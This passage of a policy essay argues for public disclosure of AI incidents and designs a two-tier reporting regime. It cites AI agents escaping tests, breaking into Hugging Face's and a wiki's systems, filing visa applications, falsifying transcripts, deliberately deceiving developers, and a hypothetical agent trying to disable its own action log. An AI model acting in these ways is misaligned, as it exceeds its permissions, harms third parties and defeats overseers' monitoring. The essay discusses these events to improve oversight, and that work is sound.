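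OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they point out. They also didn't want to discourage other companies from allowing similar investigations, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission will always face that pressure, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's permission.

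METR has said that a thorough independent investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Even from the six-day investigation, the public learned far more about the agents than it would otherwise have known. It learned much less about the people involved. The researchers' scope did not include who saw the warnings in late May, whom they told or why the tests continued. Hospital inquiries spend years on such questions. California's lawsuit may reveal more, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records that METR had no power to demand.

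## Does the public have a right to know about AI incidents?

The AI laws of California and the EU gave the public no right to what the outside researchers learned about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI chose to give the researchers access and let them publish. People who think disclosure should be a right have several reasons, and not all of them support disclosing everything to everyone.

### Why tell the public?

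The most basic argument is that people are entitled to know about dangers someone else has imposed on them. The Institute of Medicine argued this about hospitals. The argument doesn't depend on whether publicity makes anyone safer. Hugging Face's users agreed to keep their data on its platform, but not to take part in OpenAI's security tests.

Victims also need facts to seek redress. Jean Charles, for example, sued a Florida hospital for records about his sister's care. Hoefer argues that incident records would help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. The need for redress is mostly a reason to inform the victims rather than the public, but sometimes a developer can reach the victims only by telling everyone. For example, an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring system may not know there is anything to complain about.

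Voters and legislators need evidence too. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, partly to help policymakers write effective rules and partly to educate the public. If its findings were confidential, legislators could still read them, but voters couldn't. Because the Hugging Face breach was public, Californians could see that their new law didn't require it to be reported.

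Dixon and Frase also want a way for journalists, watchdogs and members of the public to report incidents, since outsiders notice things that companies and regulators miss. But their paper shows that outsiders have little information. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents. It relied on people submitting media coverage, so it couldn't include incidents that no journalist had heard of.

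Finally, publicity can check a regulator that has grown too close to the companies it oversees, as the FAA office overseeing Southwest had. Similarly, the security specialist Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people outside intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep a serious security flaw secret.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but considers the approach smart and proactive. That assessment may be right, but the public has no way to check it.

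### What existing right-to-know laws grant

The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires a company that releases more than a set quantity of certain hazardous chemicals to immediately notify emergency coordinators in every area likely to be affected (United States Code, *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, 2017). The company must tell them, as far as it knows, what escaped, roughly how much, the health risks and any precautions, such as evacuation. Local emergency plans must include a way to warn the public. The company then sends a written follow-up, which the public can read, describing what it did to contain the release. The act also created a national database of toxic releases that anyone can consult.

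Companies may keep a chemical's exact identity secret in some routine filings, but not in the emergency notice. Even in those filings, they must:

- name the general class of chemical;
- give the government the full details; and
- show, among other things, that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to their competitive position.

Anyone can petition the government to reject the claim. Officials must still make the chemical's health effects public, and a doctor treating an exposed patient can get its name by explaining why they need it and signing a confidentiality agreement. So a company can withhold a chemical's name but not its health effects, whereas Tesla has withheld the whole account of a crash.

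The emergency duty doesn't cover a release that exposes only people on the company's site, or a valve that nearly fails. The law gives the public strong rights to know about releases that reach them and leaves near misses to other systems.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, works differently. According to its preamble, people have a right to a healthy environment and need information to assert it. Under the treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, 2005), anyone can request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority must normally answer within a month. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, the authority must immediately give the people at risk any information it holds that could help them protect themselves.

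Authorities may refuse requests to protect public security, fair trials, personal data or legitimate commercial secrets, among other things. They must interpret these exceptions narrowly, weigh the public interest, explain any refusal and release whatever they can separate from the protected material. They can't use commercial secrecy to withhold emissions information that matters for protecting the environment.

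The convention puts these duties on authorities. Governments need only encourage polluters to inform the public directly. The convention also lets authorities withhold information that someone supplied voluntarily and doesn't want released, but only if the government couldn't have compelled them to supply it. An AI law that copied this exception would protect fewer near-miss reports as regulators gained more powers to demand information.

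Neither law covers AI incidents as such. If an AI agent caused a chemical leak, the company would have to give notice because of the leak.

### The industry's case for confidentiality

The Frontier Model Forum represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that such sharing depends on trust, and that its value "erodes quickly" if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It recommends that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did.

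The Forum also warns that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that deadlines too short for analysis would produce unreliable reports. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses.

These are good arguments for protecting information that companies share voluntarily. But the Forum accepts that some incidents need formal reports, which it says typically go from industry to an authority. It doesn't list the public as a recipient or explain why not. It also says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim.

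### A weakness too dangerous to explain

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the clearest recent example of information that could do harm if published immediately, although it wasn't an incident in the sense used here, since the companies had only discovered a danger.

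The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so people have to replace the affected methods, which takes much longer than installing an update. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies now planned to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than in several years' time. Publishing the attacks in December would have given criminals months to use them, and longer against slower organisations.

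The companies told the US government promptly, and the public later learned that the weaknesses existed. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Anthropic had been much more open in July about attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

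Keeping the method secret for now is clearly justified, but the secrecy about everything else is harder to judge. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected cryptographic methods.

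The partial announcement caused confusion. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went further than the agencies had. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts urged calm. The week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush the replacement, which would cost more and could take important systems down.

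But silence wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because rumours were already circulating and official guidance contained clues. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from that guidance which kind of encryption might be vulnerable. A skilled attacker could presumably do the same, while most people responsible for a website had to guess.

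The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure while people prepare defences, but argues that cryptography is strong because outsiders have spent decades trying to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument is standard in the field. It implies that secrecy about a flaw should end once people have had time to protect themselves.

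### Which objections justify silence?

| Objection | What it counts against | Does it justify telling the public nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Details help attackers | Detailed disclosure before a fix | Occasionally, and only for a time |
| Early accounts are often wrong | Immediate explanations of cause and blame | No |
| Candid reports become evidence in lawsuits | Publishing a company's own detailed analysis | No |
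| Rivals gain | Technical details | No |
| Naming discourages voluntary reports | Named disclosure | No |

Only the danger from attackers can justify complete silence, because an attacker who learns merely that a flaw exists can sometimes work out where to look. Even then, the people at risk have a claim to some warning, which may mean telling them privately first.

The 1986 chemicals law already allows for early mistakes. Companies must immediately report what they know and correct it later, so a factory is not expected to finish investigating a leak before warning its neighbours. The Forum's warning about rushed analysis is therefore a reason to set a later deadline for explaining the cause of an incident than for reporting it.

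The risk of lawsuits is a harder objection to answer, because the facts a company fears giving to a plaintiff are often the ones a victim needs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. That admission is as useful to California's lawyers as to other developers. But a victim's chance of winning isn't a good reason to withhold the facts from them. A better version of the objection is that companies will stop writing candid analyses, leaving everyone with less information. That may justify protecting the analysis, as Kentucky's court did after Marietta Jones's fall, while still releasing the basic facts.

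The Forum's members already share sensitive safety information with their main competitors, which weakens the argument that disclosure would help rivals. Their agreement limits how recipients may use the information, and publication would remove those limits. That is a reason to withhold technical details, but a company can disclose that its agent broke into someone's computer without revealing them.

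Publicly naming organisations has pushed some of them to improve, but nobody has shown how much it reduces reporting. The risk is most serious for voluntary near-miss reports, which companies may not submit if they expect to be named in the news. That risk is a poor reason to hide which company caused a serious incident that the law requires it to report.

Officials may also keep quiet because they fear panic, which was partly why NASA kept quiet about its survey of pilots. The alarm over the encryption warnings shows that this fear has some basis. But vague announcements contributed to that alarm, and a clear account of who needed to act, and how urgently, might have reduced it.

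### Four things the public might want to know

Suppose a developer's AI agent escapes from a test, gets into a hospital's systems through an unknown software flaw and changes the drug records of 300 patients. People might want to know that this happened, who was responsible, how it happened and what anyone did about it, and they have a different claim to each piece of information.

The hospital needs to know at once that the incident happened, because a nurse could give someone the wrong dose. The patients should hear as soon as the hospital can identify them, and other hospitals with the same software need a warning. The public also has a strong claim to know, but a short delay is reasonable if naming the software would invite attacks before its maker can fix it. If the developer had blocked the agent before it got out, there would be no victims to inform, and an account without names would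 probably be enough.

Patients need the name of the developer responsible for an AI incident to seek compensation, and voters need it to judge whether regulators treat powerful companies leniently. Establishing who was responsible may take time. Hugging Face announced its breach five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and waiting for OpenAI's name would only have delayed the warning. The public seldom needs the name of the engineer who set up the test. Publishing it could disgrace one employee for a failure of the whole company, much as happened to RaDonda Vaught at Vanderbilt.

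Other developers can use details of **how the incident happened** to prevent a repeat, but attackers can use them too. The developer could quickly disclose that the agent had internet access it shouldn't have had, but withhold the exact steps it used until hospitals had installed a fix. The hospital and investigators need the full account sooner, with an obligation to protect it.

**The response to an incident** is usually the safest of the four to publish, because a developer can announce that it has cut off its test agents' internet access without explaining how to break into a hospital. Aviation's confidential systems are often weak here, as the long-running problem with call signs showed. The public should also be able to find out what the regulator did, including when it decided to do nothing.

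## How would a two-tier reporting regime for AI work?

After an AI incident, victims, other developers, regulators and the public need different information, and a single reporting channel can't easily serve them all. A two-tier regime would require developers to report serious events to a regulator, and would let companies and their staff report lesser events in confidence to a different body. The Institute of Medicine recommended a similar arrangement for American hospitals. Neither California nor the EU has a two-tier regime for AI, but researchers have proposed most of its parts.

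### What researchers have proposed

In 2024 Dixon and Frase proposed three streams of reports, all going to a body outside the company. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people working with AI could voluntarily report events the law doesn't cover, and the public and journalists would have a simple way to report harm. Each stream leaves gaps on its own, because companies have little reason to volunteer reports, a mandate misses failures its drafters didn't foresee, and members of the public report only what they see.

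*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a follow-up, lists what a mandatory report should contain, including the harm and its severity, the likely causes, technical documents about the model, the people affected and the company's response. Companies would also have to report near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. Reporting would stay voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event.

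*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a stricter plan. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", using test results to argue that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. Suppose it had claimed that its model couldn't meaningfully help people without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure, and then found the model coaching someone to attack an electricity substation. It would have to report this even if the attack never took place. A government agency could then examine the model and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

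GovAI responded to the summer's break-ins with seven recommendations in September 2026. It wants the state and EU rules to cover near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions;
- rules on which data developers must keep;
- trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly; and
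- checks that companies fix what went wrong and that the rest of the industry learns from it.

| Proposal | What companies must report | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents and near misses | An independent outside body | Allowances for privacy in each industry |
| Ortega | Events that weaken a safety claim about a publicly released model | A government agency that can order changes | No safe harbour |
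| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | State and EU authorities | Trials of safe harbours |
| Frontier Model Forum | Precisely defined incidents | A designated authority | Voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report |

Wei and Heim break any reporting system down into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. They don't recommend a single design. Their nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. These cases are useful because they include failures. Ortega, by contrast, mostly defends each part of the national security plan by showing that other dangerous industries have something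 similar.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

Dixon and Frase want the mandatory tier to include near misses because these events differ from incidents only in their outcome and can show what prevented the harm. Nuclear plants already have to report near misses. Ortega notes that an American plant had to report in 2024 that part of its containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

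The Frontier Model Forum, which worries about the volume of reports, wants near-miss reporting to stay voluntary, as do others. Under a proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal hub, modelled partly on NASA's scheme for pilots, where all reporting would be voluntary.

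The worry about volume is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They found that near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary but don't have to be, and that experts agree nobody should punish a company or person for reporting their own near miss.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions, which differ on whether an agent's harmless escape from a test is a near miss or an incident. If the law treats it as an incident, most of the remaining near misses are events in which the safeguards held. The best compromise is to require developers to report important breaches of safety limits, even harmless ones, and leave blocked attempts to the confidential tier. Regulators would then learn about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face without having to read a report every time an agent tried to open a forbidden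 file.

### What to report, and to whom

California's threshold, which mostly requires serious harm, keeps the number of reports small but excludes most of the events of 2026. Ortega's threshold adapts to each model, but it gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests the agency could require a minimum set of broad claims. The plan also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss many events during testing.

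A list of observable events, like the European lists for aviation, is harder to evade because the company doesn't have to judge fault or predict a catastrophe. An AI law could require developers to report:

- a death, a serious injury or major damage;
- an agent that enters another organisation's systems without permission, or disrupts them;
- the theft or escape of a model's weights; and
- an agent that reaches the internet from an environment meant to keep it offline, or that disables the tools monitoring it.

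Someone would have to update this list as new kinds of failure appeared, and close its loopholes. For example, some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts that included the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

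Vague wording can also leave incidents unreported. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and that this may be partly because of uncertainty about the EU's definition.

Mandatory reports should go to a regulator, which can order a developer to fix the problem. Confidential reports should go to a body that can't punish anyone. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad, which is less of a concern for agencies without regulatory powers. In the US, NIST could receive the confidential reports, since it sets standards and doesn't regulate AI developers. But current federal guidance also sends voluntary reports to the NSA and CISA, and some companies may not want to confide in an intelligence agency.

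A trusted recipient isn't enough. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, because developers compete intensely and the AI industry has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's programmes. There are also few leading developers, so if one or two refused to take part, they would leave a large gap.

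Reporting would be easier for companies if they could send everything to one place. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

Dixon and Frase's public stream needs some help from developers, because people rarely complain to the government. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. The law could therefore require developers to pass on serious complaints from users.

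The public stream matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't see what people do with them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from one device to another. If someone released a worm like this, victims and security researchers would probably be the first to report it.

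### How quickly

Ortega defends the 24-hour deadline by comparing it to deadlines in other industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on how serious it is, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism. But a company may need longer than a day to understand what its agents did, which is why the Frontier Model Forum objects to short deadlines.

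Splitting the report in two deals with most of this objection. The developer could have 24 hours to send a short notice of what it knows if people are still in danger, and 72 hours otherwise. It could then have 60 days to explain the cause. It should tell victims immediately, without waiting for either report.

It's better to start the clock for mandatory reports when any employee first has good evidence of an event on the list than when senior managers accept that an incident has occurred, because a company could delay reporting by delaying that decision. The confidential tier doesn't need a reporting deadline, but it could require people to report within a set time to be protected, as American pilots must do within 10 days to qualify for a waiver.

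### Protection for companies and staff

Companies want protection from regulators and from lawsuits. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Companies' lawyers presumably think similarly.

The law could protect companies in several ways:

| Protection | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
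| None | Victims and regulators can use everything | Companies write as little as possible |
| Nobody may use the report against the company | Companies can be candid, and investigators can still find the facts elsewhere | A company still risks drawing attention to itself |
| Regulators waive penalties | Companies have a strong reason to report | A careless company can escape punishment by reporting |
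| Nobody may sue over the event | Companies have the strongest reason to report | Victims lose their claims |

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. It also suggests that developers joining a voluntary framework could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participated in good faith. This would give them a reason to keep reporting without taking anything away from victims.

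The best option for the confidential tier is to limit how regulators and plaintiffs can use the report, while still letting them obtain the developer's logs and interview its staff. In the mandatory tier, the law could protect the company's analysis of the cause but not the basic facts, and regulators should still be able to punish the conduct that led to the event. Trials of more generous protection, as GovAI recommends, would show whether companies need it.

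An engineer who reports a mistake may worry less about the company being fined than about losing their job, so employees need their own protections. The engineer should be able to report without the employer's permission, and the law would have to override any confidentiality agreement that forbids it. The receiving body would know the engineer's name so that it could ask questions, but would not pass it on. The employer could not dismiss the engineer over an honest mistake that the report disclosed. These protections won't persuade everyone to report, since Wei and Heim found that people fear reprisals even in systems where nobody else knows who they are.

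As in aviation, the protection should exclude some conduct. A manager who deliberately turned off a safeguard, falsified a log or hid an earlier incident shouldn't escape punishment by confessing. But the exclusion has to apply only to what people did. AI agents sometimes deceive their developers on purpose, and if the law treated that deception like a pilot's falsified record, it would exclude many of the reports that other developers most need.

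Routine shortcuts are harder to handle, such as when an engineer knowingly runs a test with weak isolation because everyone on the team does. The receiving body should keep the engineer's name confidential, as NASA would for a pilot who skipped a checklist, but a regulator that learned of the shortcut independently could still act.

### What the public sees, and who checks

Regulators could publish a short notice of each event reported under the mandatory tier, naming the developer and giving the date, what happened, who was affected, when the regulator learned of it and how it responded. This would be better than publishing full reports, which might help attackers, or a yearly total, which would tell people too little. The developer could ask the regulator to withhold technical details for a fixed period, giving a reason that the public could read. The public would get warnings and totals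 from the confidential tier, without names.

A two-tier regime depends on developers putting events in the right tier, so someone has to check. An auditor could take a random sample of test runs and closed security cases, read the original logs, and compare them with what the developer reported. Such checks can show how many events a reporting system misses. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that reports to the FAA covered 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

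Auditors need records to check, but Wei and Heim warn that companies may keep fewer of them if they fear a lawsuit, so GovAI's recommendation on preserving data matters. Dixon and Frase suggest building AI systems with an equivalent of a flight recorder. It would have to be inaccessible to the agents, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed.

### Moving a report to the mandatory tier

Companies will sometimes file a serious event in the confidential tier, either by mistake or to keep it quiet. An event can also look minor at first and turn out to be serious. A conversion rule would move these events to the mandatory tier:

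1. The confidential body compares each report with the list of mandatory events when it arrives, and again if new facts emerge.
2. If the event is on the list, the body tells the company, which has 72 hours to send the regulator a mandatory report.
3. If the company doesn't, the body tells the regulator what happened and which company was responsible, but not which employee reported it.
4. The original report stays confidential, and nobody may use it as evidence.
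5. A company that misfiled the event in good faith pays no penalty for doing so. A company that misfiled it deliberately loses its protection.

When a pilot reports an accident or a crime to NASA, it passes on the report with the pilot's name. An AI body should withhold the reporter's name, because the regulator can question the company without it.

The Frontier Model Forum would probably object that the conversion rule lets voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report. The rule doesn't create that duty, because the company already had to report the event. But companies can't always tell in advance how the body will classify an event, so some would hold back borderline reports. A clear list of events that must be reported would reduce this problem, and so would letting companies ask for a ruling before they identify themselves.

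### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows what each design gains and loses. Suppose AI developers have 1,000 events a year, 10 of them serious. They would report 90% of serious events if the law required it, and 40% if reporting were voluntary. They would report 40% of less serious events if the reports were confidential, but only 10% if the reports were published under their names.

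| Design | Serious events reported | Lesser events reported | Total reports | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, with a duty to report serious events | 9 | 99 | 108 | 108 |
| Keep everything confidential and voluntary | 4 | 396 | 400 | 0 |
| Two tiers | 9 | 396 | 405 | 9 |
| Two tiers, with three serious events filed as near misses | 9 | 396 | 405 | 6 |
| The same, with a conversion rule that catches two of the three | 9 | 396 | 405 | 8 |

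Under the two-tier design, the regulator and the public learn about nine of the 10 serious events. That is the reason to prefer it to full confidentiality, which collects only five fewer reports. Compared with publishing everything, the two-tier design gives up 99 public reports of lesser events and collects 297 more reports in total.

Misfiling doesn't change the total of 405 reports, so a regulator that tracked only the total wouldn't notice it. The conversion rule recovers most of the loss, but it might also discourage reporting. If companies reported 35% of lesser events instead of 40%, the rule would make two serious events public but reduce confidential reports by about 50. That could still be worthwhile if the two events were break-ins and most of the 50 missing reports would have repeated known problems.

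The result depends heavily on how much publicity deters companies from reporting. If they reported 40% of lesser events even under their own names, publishing everything would produce 405 public reports, and the confidential tier would add nothing. Nobody has measured this effect for AI developers.

### Four cases under this design

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so the breach clearly belongs in the mandatory tier. A 72-hour deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew. It could have mattered in late May, when agents were already getting onto the internet. If the tests were meant to keep them offline, OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator more than a month before the attack. The regulator might have asked how the agents got online, or it might have filed the notice and done nothing.

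The German wiki episode is a better test of the conversion rule. OpenAI might have chosen the confidential tier, because people can often post on a wiki without breaking into anything and OpenAI didn't think the episode needed its own disclosure. The body receiving the report would have seen that agents had taken over another organisation's site, and would have given OpenAI 72 hours to tell the regulator. The public could then have heard from OpenAI weeks before the outside researchers published their findings. But if OpenAI had reported nothing, there would have been no report to convert, and only an audit or a report from outsiders would have revealed the episode.

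The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed don't clearly match anything on the list because, according to Hoefer, the State Department said the model never compromised its systems. The confidential tier is therefore a reasonable place for the case, although Anthropic would still have to tell the department directly. If officials had processed any of the applications, the conversion rule could have moved the case out of the confidential tier.

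In the last case, which is hypothetical, an agent doing routine programming inside a company tries to switch off the log of its own actions, and a permission setting stops it. An engineer realises that another team's agents lack that setting and reports this in confidence. The receiving body asks a few questions, removes the names and advises every developer to check its settings. The public sees only one more near miss in a yearly total. GovAI's recommendations would probably make this report compulsory, while Ortega's plan wouldn't cover it if the company had not released the model. The confidential tier suits this case best, because nobody was harmed and the engineer's account is the most useful part of the report.

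### Where it would fail

Companies could still downgrade serious events, as Shrewsbury's maternity department did. A developer might describe a break-in as an agent having "accessed an external resource", and the receiving body might not realise that a break-in had happened. The conversion rule works only if the report contains enough detail to show that it was misfiled. Auditing the original logs would help, as would penalising deliberate misfiling more heavily than late reporting.

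Late discovery, as in the visa case, is harder to fix with a deadline. A law could require developers to monitor their agents and could count the deadline from when a competent company would have noticed the incident, but regulators and companies would argue about when that was. Ortega does not settle how actively developers should look for incidents.

Reports may not stay anonymous in such a small industry. A medication bulletin that mentions "a Canadian general hospital" could refer to any of hundreds. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so people who read a warning about an agent that filed visa applications would try to guess which member was responsible. The receiving body could describe the weakness instead of the event, or wait to publish until it had several similar reports, though waiting would leave other developers exposed. Inside the company, only two or three people may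 have known enough to write the report. Limits on how employers and regulators may use a report therefore matter more in AI than in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written it.

Finally, a company might report an incident quickly to protect itself from enforcement. Southwest disclosed its missed inspections promptly, and the FAA let it keep flying the aircraft. The White House's task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent. If agencies do this without conditions, a developer could send a report with little detail within hours of a break-in, escape a penalty and resume the same tests the next day.

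Agencies could withhold protection until the developer has stopped the dangerous activity and an independent reviewer has confirmed the fix, and could refuse it if the same failure happens again. But these conditions would make protection less certain for honest companies, and some might decide not to risk reporting. That is a good reason to test safe harbours on a small scale first, as GovAI suggests.
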